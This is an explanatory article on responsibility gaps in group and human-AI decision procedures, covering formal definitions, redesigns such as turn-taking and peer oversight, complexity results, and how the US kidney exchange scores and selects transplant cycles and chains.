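Committees can also reach decisions that all their members reject. Suppose three people must decide whether to interview a job applicant. They will invite her if a majority thinks she is good at research, a majority thinks she is good at teaching, and a majority thinks she is good at administration. Each member doubts a different one of these, so each would turn her down. But each criterion gets two votes out of three, so the committee invites her.

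The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that nobody is responsible in cases like this, because everyone voted honestly and opposed the result. Braham and van Hees reply that each member could have voted No on every criterion, so the gap exists only if voting strategically is morally forbidden.

Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, ask whether such committees can have responsibility gaps even if members can vote strategically. They hold a member responsible for a decision if another ballot would have been at least as good at avoiding it no matter how the others voted, and better in some cases. By this definition, the interview committee has no gap, because voting No on everything is always the best way to avoid inviting the applicant.

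Their example of a gap involves three experts who advise a government on farm policy. They vote on whether the policy would create serious inequality among farmers, whether it would produce a food surplus, and whether the country needs one. The government adopts the policy only if the majority expects no serious inequality and gives the same answer to the other two questions. All three experts say that there would be no serious inequality, that there would be a surplus, and that the country does not need one, so the government rejects the policy.

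An expert who wanted to avoid the rejection could have denied that there would be a surplus. But if the other two had agreed that the country needed a surplus and disagreed about whether the policy would produce one, that denial would have caused a rejection. Every other ballot has a similar problem, so each expert did as much as possible to avoid the rejection, and none is responsible for it.

Duijf and Van De Putte prove a general rule for committees of this kind, as long as no question requires unanimity. Some ballots do as much as possible to avoid a given decision. There is no responsibility gap for that decision exactly when, for each of these ballots, the group would avoid the decision if everyone cast that ballot. The farm experts fail this test because they all cast such a ballot and the result was still a rejection.

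An ordinary majority vote satisfies the rule without a dictator. Naumov and Tao's theorem therefore needs a dictator because it requires that a responsible agent could have guaranteed a different outcome. If having had a better option is enough for responsibility, agents can share power without creating a gap.

### Having a winning move without knowing it

In 2017, two candidates for a seat on Northumberland County Council in England tied and drew straws to decide the winner. In Naumov and Tao's version, Alice holds a long and a short straw so that Bob cannot tell them apart, and he picks one. If he picks the losing straw, the original definition makes him responsible for losing, because picking the other straw would have guaranteed victory. This is clearly wrong, because he could not have known which straw to pick.

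Naumov and Tao therefore require an agent to have known how to guarantee the other outcome. In the simplest case, this means the same move would have worked in every situation the agent could not tell apart from the real one. Bob would have won the seat by picking the left straw only if Alice had put the winning straw there. He therefore did not know how to win, and nobody is responsible for his loss.

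This change also complicates the theorem about dictators. Naumov and Tao define two kinds:

- An epistemic dictator knows how to guarantee Yes and also knows how to guarantee No.
- A semi-epistemic dictator knows how to guarantee one of the outcomes and has a strategy for the other, but may not know what it is.

If every path has an epistemic dictator, there are no gaps, for the same reason as before. If there are no gaps, every path has at least a semi-epistemic dictator. Neither converse is true, so the gap-free processes lie strictly between the two kinds of elected dictatorship.

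A semi-epistemic dictator is not enough to prevent a gap. Suppose Bob can also withdraw from the contest and let Alice have the seat. He now knows how to lose, and he still has a winning move but does not know which one it is, so he is a semi-epistemic dictator. He is responsible if he wins, because he could have withdrawn, but there is still a gap if he picks the losing straw.

A process can also be gap-free without an epistemic dictator on every path. Naumov and Tao prove this with an abstract tree, which we can illustrate with an office. A manager sends an application to Carol or to Bob. If Carol gets it, she approves or rejects it, but she puts rejected applications on Bob's desk without telling him she has rejected them. Bob cannot tell whether an application on his desk is still open. If it is, he can approve it immediately, interview the applicant, or return it to the manager for a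 decision. An interview would reveal that the application was open, and he could then approve or reject it. If Carol has already rejected it, nothing he does changes the outcome.

Suppose the application is open and Bob approves it immediately. He is responsible because he knew how to guarantee a rejection, by asking for an interview and then saying no. But he did not know how to guarantee an approval, since Carol might already have rejected the application, so he was not an epistemic dictator. Nobody else on that path was one either. On every other path, Carol, Bob or the manager knowingly has the final say, so the process has no gaps.

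### Frankfurt's objection

Harry Frankfurt stated the principle of alternative possibilities in order to argue that it was false. The principle holds that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Papers in this field still usually trace counterfactual responsibility to him, and Jiang and Naumov call it "Frankfurt's definition". Mohsen and Naumov (2026) acknowledge in a footnote to *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* that he constructed examples in which the principle fails.

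In Harry Frankfurt's best-known example, Jones acts for his own reasons while Black stands ready to make him act if he wavers. It seems wrong to excuse Jones because of a plan that he knew nothing about and that had no effect on him.

Suppose the action is poisoning Smith. Jones had no strategy that guaranteed Smith's survival, because Black might have stepped in. Black had no such strategy either, because Jones might have poisoned Smith without any encouragement. By Naumov and Tao's definition, nobody is responsible for Smith's death. If we remove Black from the story, Jones becomes responsible, although he thinks and does the same things.

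One reply is to describe the outcome more narrowly. Jones could not have prevented Smith's death, but he could have prevented a death caused by his own free decision to poison Smith. This saves the definition, but the same kind of redescription would eliminate many other gaps, so whether a gap exists would depend on how we describe the harm. For example, the officer who refused to turn the key could not have guaranteed a launch, but could have prevented "a failure to launch caused by this officer's refusal".

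Braham and van Hees have a better answer to at least one version of the example. They ask whether a person could have avoided contributing to the outcome, not whether the person could have prevented it. If Black planned to shoot Smith himself, Jones could have avoided contributing by doing nothing, so Jones is responsible for the death he caused.

Frankfurt attacked the principle that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. The definition goes further by also treating the ability to prevent an outcome as sufficient for responsibility, which can make blameless people responsible.

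Jiang and Naumov describe a real crash involving an uncle of one of them. When a traffic light turned yellow, he braked, as a law-abiding driver should. A lorry behind him hit his car, broke his neck and pushed him through the junction. Jiang and Naumov note that the lorry's driver could not have prevented the crash by braking, and that the uncle, a nuclear physicist, must have known how much inertia a lorry has.

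If the uncle could have avoided the crash by driving on, he is counterfactually responsible for it. But it would be harsh to blame him for stopping at a yellow light. If anyone was at fault, it was probably the lorry driver, for following too closely, but that happened before the tree starts. As with the dancers who forgot to agree on a colour, the result depends on where we start the tree.

### Taking away the last chance

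Under another definition, Jones is responsible whether or not he could have saved Smith. An agent has seeing-to-it responsibility for an outcome if the agent's act guaranteed it, whatever the others did, and the outcome was not already inevitable. Jones's poison guaranteed Smith's death. The officer who refused to turn the key guaranteed that the missiles would not launch, and so did the President in the case where the order never came.

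When people act one after another, guaranteeing an outcome usually means removing the last chance of avoiding it. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, argues that this is not enough to deserve credit for ensuring the outcome. Suppose a doctor has a treatment that is certain to cure a dangerously ill patient, but waits six days before giving it. The doctor does not deserve credit for ensuring the patient's survival, since the patient could have died during the wait. Shi therefore also requires that the agent could have guaranteed the outcome from the start and never lost that ability.

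Shi's main example is Barry Beach, who was serving a 100-year sentence for murder in Montana when his lawyer asked for clemency in 2014. Under state law, the Governor could free him only if a board recommended it. If the board refused, it saw to it that Beach stayed in prison, but nobody was counterfactually responsible for keeping him there, because the board could not have guaranteed his release and the Governor never had a choice.

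Shi proves that when only two agents take turns, at least one is always responsible for an avoidable outcome, either counterfactually or for seeing to it. Adding a third agent can create a gap. In December 2014, Montana legislators introduced a bill that would let the Governor grant clemency without the board's support. If the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then refused clemency, nobody would have been responsible in either sense. The board could no longer guarantee from the start that Beach would stay in prison, because the legislature could have bypassed it by passing the bill. The legislature could not have guaranteed his release, because the Governor might have refused.

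Someone would still have been responsible for the gap. The legislature could have ensured that the Governor was responsible for whatever happened to Beach by passing the bill, and the board could have done the same by recommending clemency. Shi calls this higher-order responsibility. There can also be a gap in responsibility for the gap, and so on, but Shi proves that in any finite process of this kind, somebody is responsible at some level.

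In reality, the state's House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the Governor freed Beach in November.

Simultaneous votes are harder for both definitions. Mohsen and Naumov imagine three people voting by majority on whether to kill a cat. All three vote to kill it. No single voter could have saved the cat, and no single vote guaranteed its death, so nobody is responsible under either definition. Mohsen and Naumov think most people would hold all three responsible, because each could have voted to spare it. Duijf and Van De Putte's definition is based on this idea, but Mohsen and Naumov note that it makes sense only when everyone acts once and at the same time.

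### When nothing is guaranteed

People can rarely guarantee an outcome. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, May 2026) replaces guarantees with probabilities. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. The first car has a 20% chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and the second has a 60% chance. The cars crash if neither stops.

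Suppose neither car brakes, and they crash. Neither could have guaranteed safety by braking, so neither is counterfactually responsible by Naumov and Tao's definition. Mu and Najib instead calculate how likely a crash would have been if some of the cars had behaved as they did and the rest had done their best to prevent it:

| Cars that behave as they did | Lowest chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
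| Only the first | 0.60 |
| Only the second | 0.20 |
| Both | 1.00 |

They then divide responsibility using the Shapley value, the same averaging rule that Friedenberg and Halpern use. The first car adds 0.48 to the risk if we count it first and 0.80 if we count it second, so its share is the average, 0.64. The second car's share is 0.24. The first car has the larger share because it had a better chance of stopping.

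The shares add up to 0.88, which is the part of the risk the cars could have avoided. Nobody is responsible for the remaining 0.12, which is the chance that both would have slid into the junction even if they had braked. If both cars brake and still crash, each has a share of zero.

We can apply the same method to the earlier examples, where the outcomes do not depend on chance:

| What happened | Counterfactually responsible | Responsible for seeing to it | Mu and Najib's shares |
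|---|---|---|---|
| The President and both officers launch the missiles | All three | Nobody | 1/3 each |
| The President orders a launch and one officer refuses | Nobody | That officer | 1 for that officer |
| Three people vote unanimously to kill a cat | Nobody | Nobody | 1/3 each |

As with Friedenberg and Halpern's method, a collective gap can no longer arise just because no individual could guarantee a different outcome, so avoiding such a gap doesn't require a dictator. Each person's share also shrinks as more people take part, as it does in their method.

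But Mu and Najib's method does not account for what people know. If Bob picks the losing straw, he and Alice each get half the responsibility for his loss, because he would have won if either of them had chosen differently. Naumov and Tao changed their definition to avoid blaming people in Bob's position. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility, and their shares are better understood as measuring how much each agent's behaviour added to an avoidable risk.

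## Redesigning a decision so that someone is always responsible

The salsa dancers could have avoided their responsibility gap by choosing their costumes one after another. Several recent papers look for changes of this kind, which alter who decides what, when, and with what information. *Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) proposes making this a research field, partly because AI agents can follow procedures that are too complicated for people. In most of this work, someone is again "responsible" if they could have prevented the harm whatever the others did.

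### Taking turns

To stay in the competition, Ann has to match at least one of the two men. Jiang and Naumov compare what happens when the dancers choose all at once and when they choose in turn, seeing the earlier choices:

| Order | Responsible for a mismatch |
|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann and Charles |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann |

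If Ann chooses first, she cannot guarantee a match, because both men may pick other colours. Bob can then pick her colour, and if he doesn't, Charles still can, so both men are responsible. If Ann chooses last, neither man can force a match, but she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible.

Traffic rules work in a similar way. Jiang and Naumov (2025) point out in *Higher-Order Responsibility* that give-way signs and the rule of priority to the right determine which driver must decide after the other, so that a particular driver is responsible if there is an accident.

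Taking turns does not always help. In Shi's clemency example, nobody is responsible if the board decides first and refuses. Jiang and Naumov describe a version in which the state executes a prisoner and a DNA test later shows that he was innocent. They point out that letting the governor decide first would not close the gap, because the board and the governor would just swap roles.

The order can change who is responsible even when everyone's opinions stay the same. Suppose the board favours clemency and the governor opposes it. If the board goes first, the governor is responsible for the execution, but if the governor goes first, nobody is.

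Changing the order in which agents decide also cannot reduce the number of responsible agents if several of them could already have prevented the harm. Suppose the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. Each factory can save the fish by not polluting, whichever decides first.

Hiding information can reduce the number of responsible agents. Naumov imagines three self-driving cars that will crash at a junction only if all three slow down or all three keep their speed. If they choose in turn, the second and third cars can each prevent the crash by doing the opposite of the first, so both are responsible if it happens. If the second car cannot see what the first has chosen, only the third is responsible. But the second car can then no longer make sure that nobody crashes, which is a serious drawback.

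### Putting decisions in the same hands

Another remedy is to give one agent control over several decisions. Mohsen and Naumov describe three factories that must each dump waste in one of two lakes. The first can use lake A or B, the second B or C, and the third C or A. If two factories use the same lake, its fish die, and the aim is to keep the fish alive in all three lakes.

Suppose the factories decide in that order and the first chooses A. The second should choose B, which leaves C free for the third. If the second chooses C instead, the third has no safe option, since both of its lakes already contain waste. Nobody is responsible for the dead fish, because neither of the first two factories could have been sure that the third would cooperate. Of the eight possible sequences of choices, six kill fish, and in four of those six nobody is responsible.

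Putting one company in charge of the last two factories closes all four gaps. Whichever lake the first factory uses, the company can send its waste to the other two lakes, so it is responsible whenever fish die. If the company runs the first two factories instead, all four gaps remain because it cannot control the third.

This works only if the company acts as one agent. If each factory has its own manager and neither can overrule the other, the company as a whole could have saved the fish but perhaps no person in it could, which moves the responsibility gap inside the company.

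### Two or more safeguards

Mohsen and Naumov say a procedure has peer k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for each harmful outcome. Peer 1-oversight means there is no responsibility gap. When k is higher, several agents could each have prevented the harm.

Their example has six factories and three lakes. Each lake is within reach of four factories, and its fish die only if all four dump their waste there. A single AI agent that chooses for every factory can always save the fish, which gives one-oversight. Suppose instead that one agent chooses for the first three factories and another for the last three. Either agent can put one load in each lake. The other can then add at most two to any lake, so no lake receives four. Each agent can therefore save the fish on its own, which gives two-oversight.

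Dividing the factories among three agents, with two factories each, also gives two-oversight, but the third agent is unnecessary. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves k-oversight, then some division among just k agents does too.

They also give an algorithm that decides whether k-oversight is possible. It starts from a map of every decision point, the moves available there, and the harmful endings. It ignores who currently controls each decision, and works backwards:

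1. Put every harmful ending at level 0, along with every point from which harm is unavoidable.
2. Put a remaining point at level 1 if it has a move to level 0, or if all its moves lead to points that already have a level.
3. Repeat for level 2 and above until no more points can receive a level.

The level is the smallest number of wrong turns that could lead to unavoidable harm. k-oversight is achievable if the starting point is at level k or higher, or has no level because harm is impossible. Otherwise, no division of control will achieve it. The three-factory problem starts at level 1, so no division of control can make two agents responsible every time fish die.

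The levels also show how to divide control among k agents. One agent makes every decision at level 1, another makes those at level 2, and so on up to level k. No move lowers the level by more than one, and every decision point has a move that does not lower it. Harm can therefore happen only if each of the k agents makes a move that lowers the level when it could have avoided doing so.

The algorithm is fast, in that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the map. But the division it produces may be awkward to use. Agents control levels rather than factories, so which agent directs a factory might depend on what the earlier factories did.

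Two-oversight is also diffusion of responsibility, which Jiang and Naumov regard as a defect. When two agents can each prevent a harm, each may leave it to the other and blame the other afterwards. Mohsen and Naumov see the second agent as protection in case the first is faulty or malicious. They are right that it adds a chance to prevent the harm, but this is worth little if neither agent checks what the other does. Two AI agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake. If every agent is a program, the arrangement closes the collective gap but leaves the agency gap open.

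### Responsible for leaving nobody responsible

Suppose a conference receives a paper and nobody reviews it. If the chair assigned the paper to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair forgot to assign it, nobody is responsible for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for that gap. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. If the chair falls ill and nobody takes over, there is a gap at the second level too.

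An example with two factories shows how to calculate second-order responsibility. Each factory holds 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. Factory A decides first, and factory B sees what A has done. If A holds back and B pollutes, B is responsible for the deaths. If A pollutes, neither is responsible, because A could not have guaranteed that B wouldn't pollute anyway, and B could no longer save the fish. But A could have ensured that B would be responsible for any deaths by holding back, so A is second-order responsible.

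If we add a third factory that decides last, A becomes third-order responsible when it pollutes. A could have ensured, by not polluting, that somebody was responsible for the deaths, or at least for the fact that no factory was responsible for them.

Jiang and Naumov also strengthen Shi's theorem that, for any avoidable harm, somebody is responsible at some level. They show that when n agents each act once, in a fixed order, somebody is responsible at level n or lower. For ten agents with two options each, this lowers the bound from 1,023, which Shi's more general result gives, to 10.

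This remedy takes no power from anyone, because it keeps the procedure and changes only how we describe the result. In the factory example the description is also roundabout, since seeing-to-it responsibility already covers the fact that Factory A poisoned the fish. Higher-order responsibility is more useful when neither of the simpler definitions makes anyone responsible, as could have happened in Montana if legislators had rejected the clemency bill.

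### Checking for gaps

Whoever redesigns a procedure also has to check that it has no gaps. This is easy with a complete map of the possible choices, but the map can be enormous. If 40 people each vote yes or no in turn, there are about a trillion possible sequences of votes. A short formula, such as "at least 25 people must vote yes", can describe the whole procedure. Jiang and Naumov ask how hard it is to check a procedure described by such a formula.

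A procedure is gap-free if, *for every* sequence of choices that ends in harm, *there is* an agent with an alternative move that prevents the harm *for every* later response. This definition has three alternating layers of "for every" and "there is". Computer scientists call the class of problems with this pattern Π3, where Π means that the first layer is "for every" and 3 is the number of layers.

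Checking for diffusion takes only two layers of quantifiers, which puts the problem in Π2. To rule out diffusion, for every harmful sequence and every pair of alternative moves by two agents, there must be later responses that would have defeated at least one of those moves.

Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for gaps is Π3-complete and checking for diffusion is Π2-complete, where "complete" means at least as hard as any other problem in the class. An always-fast method for either one would yield an always-fast method for every problem in NP, a class that includes many scheduling and routing puzzles. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

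Checking for both properties together, meaning that exactly one agent is responsible for every harm, is only Π2-complete. The problem is in a lower class than checking that at least one agent is responsible, which is surprising because adding a requirement does not usually make a problem easier. Higher-order responsibility makes the problem harder, since each extra order raises it two levels in the polynomial hierarchy. Jiang and Naumov show that checking whether second-order responsibility closes every gap is Π5-complete.

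These results are consistent with Mohsen and Naumov's fast algorithm, which starts from the complete map. They also concern the worst case, so many real procedures may still be easy to check.

### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that for some groups of people and AI systems, no acceptable way of assigning responsibility exists. One of their examples is a hospital where a diagnostic program informs a treatment program, a doctor reviews the treatment program's advice, and the doctor's updates go back to the diagnostic program. They divide the responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, which must satisfy four axioms:

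- Attributability: an agent has a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
- Foreseeability bound: an agent's share is no larger than the probability it could have given the outcome, based on what it knew and what it did.
- Non-vacuity: at least one agent's share reaches some minimum size.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only to groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI system. Each AI system has an autonomy score, which is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the system acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest score of any AI system in such a loop, and |C_min| is the number of agents in the smallest loop. According to the theorem, nothing can satisfy all four axioms if Λ is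 greater than 1 − 1/|C_min|. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the Accountability Horizon.

The result comes from capping each agent's share while requiring the shares to add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no agent in the loop can give the loop's outcome a probability above 1 − Λ, so no share can be larger than that. Agents outside the loop have no share, because they do not affect the outcome. For a loop of three agents, the arithmetic is:

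| Λ | Largest share for each agent | Largest total | Can the shares add up to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.175 (the hospital) | 0.825 | 2.475 | Yes |
| 0.667 (the threshold) | 0.333 | 1.000 | Just |
| 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.900 | No, 0.100 is left over |

Non-vacuity plays no part in the conflict, but there are reasons to reject each of the other three axioms.

The foreseeability bound is the least plausible axiom. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1% chance of killing someone and does so. The axiom limits the driver's share of responsibility to 1%, and if nobody else was involved, the other 99% belongs to no one. The axioms therefore conflict even without a loop or an AI system. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold, but they get this result by assuming that the agents' probabilities add up to at least 1.

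The cap of 1 − Λ is also doubtful. Suppose an AI system with a score close to 1 picks at random between two treatments, neither of which the doctor would approve. The cap implies that the probability she gives each treatment must be close to zero. But if she knows how the system chooses, she should give each a probability of one half, because being unable to predict which treatment it will pick doesn't make both unlikely.

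Danaher would reject completeness because he thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, and Mu and Najib deliberately leave unavoidable risk unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that unassigned responsibility is a failure of governance, and that relaxing completeness only moves the threshold. If the shares had to add up to only 0.9, the threshold for three agents would rise from 0.667 to 0.70.

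People who see responsibility as belonging to a whole community would reject Attributability. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, and concede that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group to have caused the outcome. Their model also leaves out whoever built the loop and decided how much autonomy to give the AI systems.

Strangely, the formula implies that a designer could close the gap by adding an agent who understands the system no better than the others do. If Λ is 0.70, adding a fourth agent to the three-agent loop raises the largest total from 0.90 to 1.20. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but acknowledge that this shows only that the model is internally consistent.

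### The price of closing a gap

A dictator closes every responsibility gap, but as Naumov acknowledges, many people would not want one. According to Shi, many American states have clemency boards to prevent corruption and favouritism by governors. Letting the Governor of Montana free a prisoner without the board's support closes the gap in the Beach case but removes that protection.

A state could instead let either the board or the governor grant clemency alone. Both would then be responsible if the state executed an innocent prisoner. But if the board freed a dangerous prisoner, nobody would be responsible, because the governor could not stop the release and the board could not have stopped the governor from pardoning the prisoner later. This change moves the gap from wrongful executions to wrongful releases. Naumov and Tao's theorem about elected dictatorships implies that closing both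 gaps requires someone who can decide the case either way.

The conflict is milder when only one outcome is harmful. In the six-factory example, each of the two agents can save the fish without having to control the other, and sharing power this way even adds protection.

Insisting that only one agent is ever responsible is a more restrictive requirement. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove that when two agents take turns and see each other's moves, the only way to avoid diffusion is to make one of them a dictator. With more agents, the procedure must be an elected dictatorship.

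They illustrate the choice with American history. In most of the thirteen colonies, a bill needed the approval of the assembly, the governor and the English king, so all three were responsible for every law that passed. Under the Articles of Confederation, no one could veto Congress's laws, so Congress alone was always responsible, but it also had unlimited power to legislate. The Constitution brought back some diffusion of responsibility. If the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's defeat. These examples treat Congress as a single agent, although there may be responsibility gaps among its hundreds of members.

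A responsible agent may also have too little time or information to use its power. Naumov models the fatal Uber crash in Tempe as a case in which the software hands control to the operator shortly before the collision and she fails to brake. Both are responsible, since the software could have avoided the crash by keeping control. To leave one responsible agent, Naumov suggests letting the operator decide when to take over. The software then can't guarantee safety by itself, so she alone is responsible.

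This redesign removes the diffusion of responsibility by turning the operator into a moral crumple zone. She takes the blame for the crash, even though the redesign does not help her see the pedestrian sooner or give her longer to react. We could protect her by holding her responsible only if she also knew in time how to prevent the crash. But then, if she did not know, no one is responsible, and there is a responsibility gap again.

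## How a kidney exchange decides who gets a transplant

Kidney exchanges are real, unlike most of the factories and lakes in the work on redesigning decisions. The American national exchange also publishes its rules. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which Congress created in 1984 to coordinate transplants, has run that exchange since 2010.

### Incompatible donors

People whose kidneys have failed need a transplant or dialysis, which typically takes 12 hours a week. *Practical Algorithms for Resource Allocation and Decision Making* (McElfresh, 2021) reports five-year survival rates of 66% on dialysis and 90% after a transplant. About 100,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney at any time, and only about 15% of patients on the waiting list get one within two years. A relative or friend can shorten the wait by donating a kidney, but many willing donors are incompatible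 with the patient they want to help.

Whether a donor can give to a patient depends partly on blood type. Type O donors can give to patients of any blood type, but type O patients can normally receive only from type O donors. Type A donors can give to A or AB patients, type B donors to B or AB patients, and type AB donors only to AB patients.

The other reason is tissue type. A patient may have antibodies that would attack the donor's tissue, often because of an earlier transplant or blood transfusion. Doctors use a score called CPRA (calculated panel reactive antibody) to estimate the percentage of donors that a patient's antibodies rule out. A patient with a CPRA of 98 can accept a kidney from only about one donor in 50, before considering blood type.

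Strong drugs can sometimes overcome incompatibility. Aziz, Cseh and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Kidney Exchange with Immunosuppressants*, note that Japan and Korea have used these drugs successfully for years, but that the drugs are expensive and can have side effects. Patients with incompatible donors can instead trade donors with each other.

### Cycles and chains

In McElfresh's simplest example, a wife cannot give a kidney to her husband, and a mother cannot give one to her daughter. But the wife is compatible with the daughter and the mother with the husband, so the two pairs swap donors. This is a cycle of two pairs. In a cycle of three, the first two donors each give to the next pair's patient, and the third gives to the first pair's patient.

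Hospitals perform all the operations in a cycle at about the same time. Suppose the wife gave her kidney to the daughter on Monday, and the mother was due to give hers to the husband on Friday. If the mother fell ill or changed her mind on Wednesday, the husband would not get a transplant, and his wife would have no spare kidney left to trade.

This is also why cycles are short. Each pair needs two operations, so a cycle of three needs six surgical teams and six operating rooms at once. One cancellation stops the whole cycle. OPTN (2024) allows only cycles of two or three pairs. Each donor's operation must start within 24 hours of the previous one, and none can start until every hospital has agreed to proceed. Longer cycles would help some patients, but McElfresh cites theoretical work showing that cycles of two and three achieve most of the possible benefit.

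Chains can be longer because they begin with a non-directed donor, who offers a kidney without being paired with a patient. That donor gives to the first pair's patient, the first pair's donor gives to the second pair's patient, and so on. Every patient receives a kidney before their own donor gives one. If a donor backs out, the next patient misses the planned transplant but still has a donor who can take part in another exchange.

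The operations in a chain can therefore take place weeks apart. The first reported chain of this kind, in 2009, included ten transplants over eight months. OPTN sets no limit on chain length, but schedules each donor's operation within 21 days of their own patient's transplant. The last donor either gives to someone on the ordinary waiting list or waits as a "bridge donor" to continue the chain later.

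### Choosing the best set of swaps

To find the possible swaps, the exchange builds a compatibility graph. Each pair has a dot, and so does each non-directed donor. An arrow goes from one dot to another when the donor at the first could give to the patient at the second. Each arrow is a possible transplant, and its weight is the number of points the exchange gives it. A cycle is a closed loop of arrows, and a chain is a path that starts from a non-directed donor.

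Two cycles that share a pair cannot both go ahead, because a donor can give only one kidney. The exchange therefore looks for the set of non-overlapping cycles and chains with the greatest total weight. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, write this as an integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which the unknowns must be whole numbers:

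maximise Σ w(c) × x(c), adding over every permitted cycle and chain c

subject to Σ x(c) ≤ 1 for every dot v, adding over the cycles and chains that include v

The symbols work as follows:

- x(c) is 1 if the exchange chooses cycle or chain c, and 0 if it does not.
- w(c) is the total weight of the transplants in c.
- v is a pair or a non-directed donor. The second line ensures that nobody takes part in more than one chosen cycle or chain.

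Freedman and colleagues give an example with three pairs. Pair 2 has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B. Pairs 1 and 3 each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. Pair 2 can swap with either pair 1 or pair 3, but pairs 1 and 3 cannot swap with each other.

If every transplant has a weight of 1, each of the two possible cycles has a weight of 2. The program is to maximise 2x₁₂ + 2x₂₃ subject to x₁₂ + x₂₃ ≤ 1, where x₁₂ represents the swap between pairs 1 and 2, and x₂₃ the swap between pairs 2 and 3. Two solutions tie for the best total of 2, one leaving out the patient in pair 1 and the other leaving out the patient in pair 3. Freedman and colleagues point out that the result depends on details of the solver, the software that searches for the answer. If the solver keeps the first best solution it finds, for example, the order of the pairs in a file determines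 whether the patient in pair 1 or the patient in pair 3 gets a kidney.

Three pairs are easy to compare by hand, but a pool of 250 pairs has 31,125 possible swaps between two pairs and about 5.1 million possible cycles of three. Incompatibility rules out most of these, but the rest overlap, and the number of ways to combine them is far larger.

If an exchange allows only swaps between two pairs, and each non-directed donor gives to just one patient, some methods always find the best set quickly. The same is true if cycles and chains can be any length. But if cycles can include at most three pairs, the problem is NP-hard, so probably no method always solves it quickly. There is probably no always-fast method for checking a procedure for responsibility gaps either.

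In practice, good solvers handle hundreds of pairs and thousands of possible transplants in a fraction of a second, but the result is hard to check by hand. A doctor could confirm that the chosen cycles do not overlap and could add up their points, but could not confirm that no other set scores higher.

### Priority points

Exchanges usually give some transplants more weight than others. *OK Google* (McElfresh, Schnickel and colleagues, 2018), a set of slides for a bioethics conference, lists the points that the national exchange used at the time. It compares a 16-year-old who needed a second kidney with a 30-year-old who had once donated an organ. The teenager had lost the first kidney after not following medical advice, and had developed many antibodies as a result. The teenager's transplant scored 325 points and the former donor's 250. The points took account of the antibodies but not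 of their cause.

A year later the exchange changed many of the values. OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019) explains that the old system did not fully account for how hard it is to match some pairs.

| Reason for points | Points in 2018 | Points since October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Every transplant | 100 | 100 |
| Patient once donated an organ | 150 | 150 |
| Patient was under 18 on joining | 100 | 100 |
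| Exact tissue match | 200 | 10 |
| Same hospital registered the patient and the donor | 25 | 75 |
| Patient and donor in the same region or local area | 25 for each | 0 |
| Patient's antibodies | 125 if CPRA is 80 or more | 0 to 2,000, rising with CPRA |
| Patient's blood type | 0 | 0 for AB, up to 100 for O |
| Blood type of the patient's own donor | 0 | 0 for O, up to 500 for AB |
| Patient lost their donor in a failed exchange | 0 | 1,000,000 |

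The points for the donor's blood type make up for the difficulty of trading some kidneys. The donor's kidney will go to somebody else, and if the donor has type AB, only AB patients can use it, so few pairs will want to trade.

Patients now also gain 0.07 points for each day since they joined, or about 26 a year. This makes exact ties like the one between pairs 1 and 3 less likely, since one extra day of waiting can break them.

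These values still applied in the policy that took effect on 31 October 2024. HRSA's *Policies* (2025), a list of rule changes from the federal agency that oversees the network, shows one later change to the kidney exchange. That change, in September 2025, concerned blood-type matching and medical checks on donors but did not change the points.

### Two surprising results

The highest total score does not always mean the most transplants. McElfresh and colleagues give an example in which a non-directed donor can make possible either one transplant worth 425 points or four worth 100 each. The single transplant is chosen because 425 is more than 400, and three fewer people get a kidney. A score of 425 was realistic under the 2018 rules, since a patient with a CPRA of 80 or more would have received that score for a perfect tissue match (100 + 200 + 125).

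A patient with more points can also lose to a patient with fewer. In another of their examples, patient X has 220 points and patient Y has 150, but Y gets the kidney. This can happen because the exchange compares the total points of whole chains. If X's transplant would follow one worth 100 points, X's chain totals 320. If Y's would follow one worth 200, Y's chain totals 350, and the exchange chooses it.

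Both results are still possible under the current points. Freedman and colleagues describe four pairs, which we can score using the new table:

| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type | Points for the patient's transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | O | 100 |
| 2 | O | A | 450 |
| 3 | A | AB | 625 |
| 4 | O | AB | 700 |

Pair 1 can join a cycle with pairs 2 and 3, or swap with pair 4 alone. If all the patients have just joined the exchange and have few antibodies, the cycle scores 1,175 points and the swap 800, so the exchange chooses the cycle. But if the patient in pair 4 has a CPRA of 95, the swap gains another 500 points, and the exchange chooses it even though it yields two transplants instead of three.

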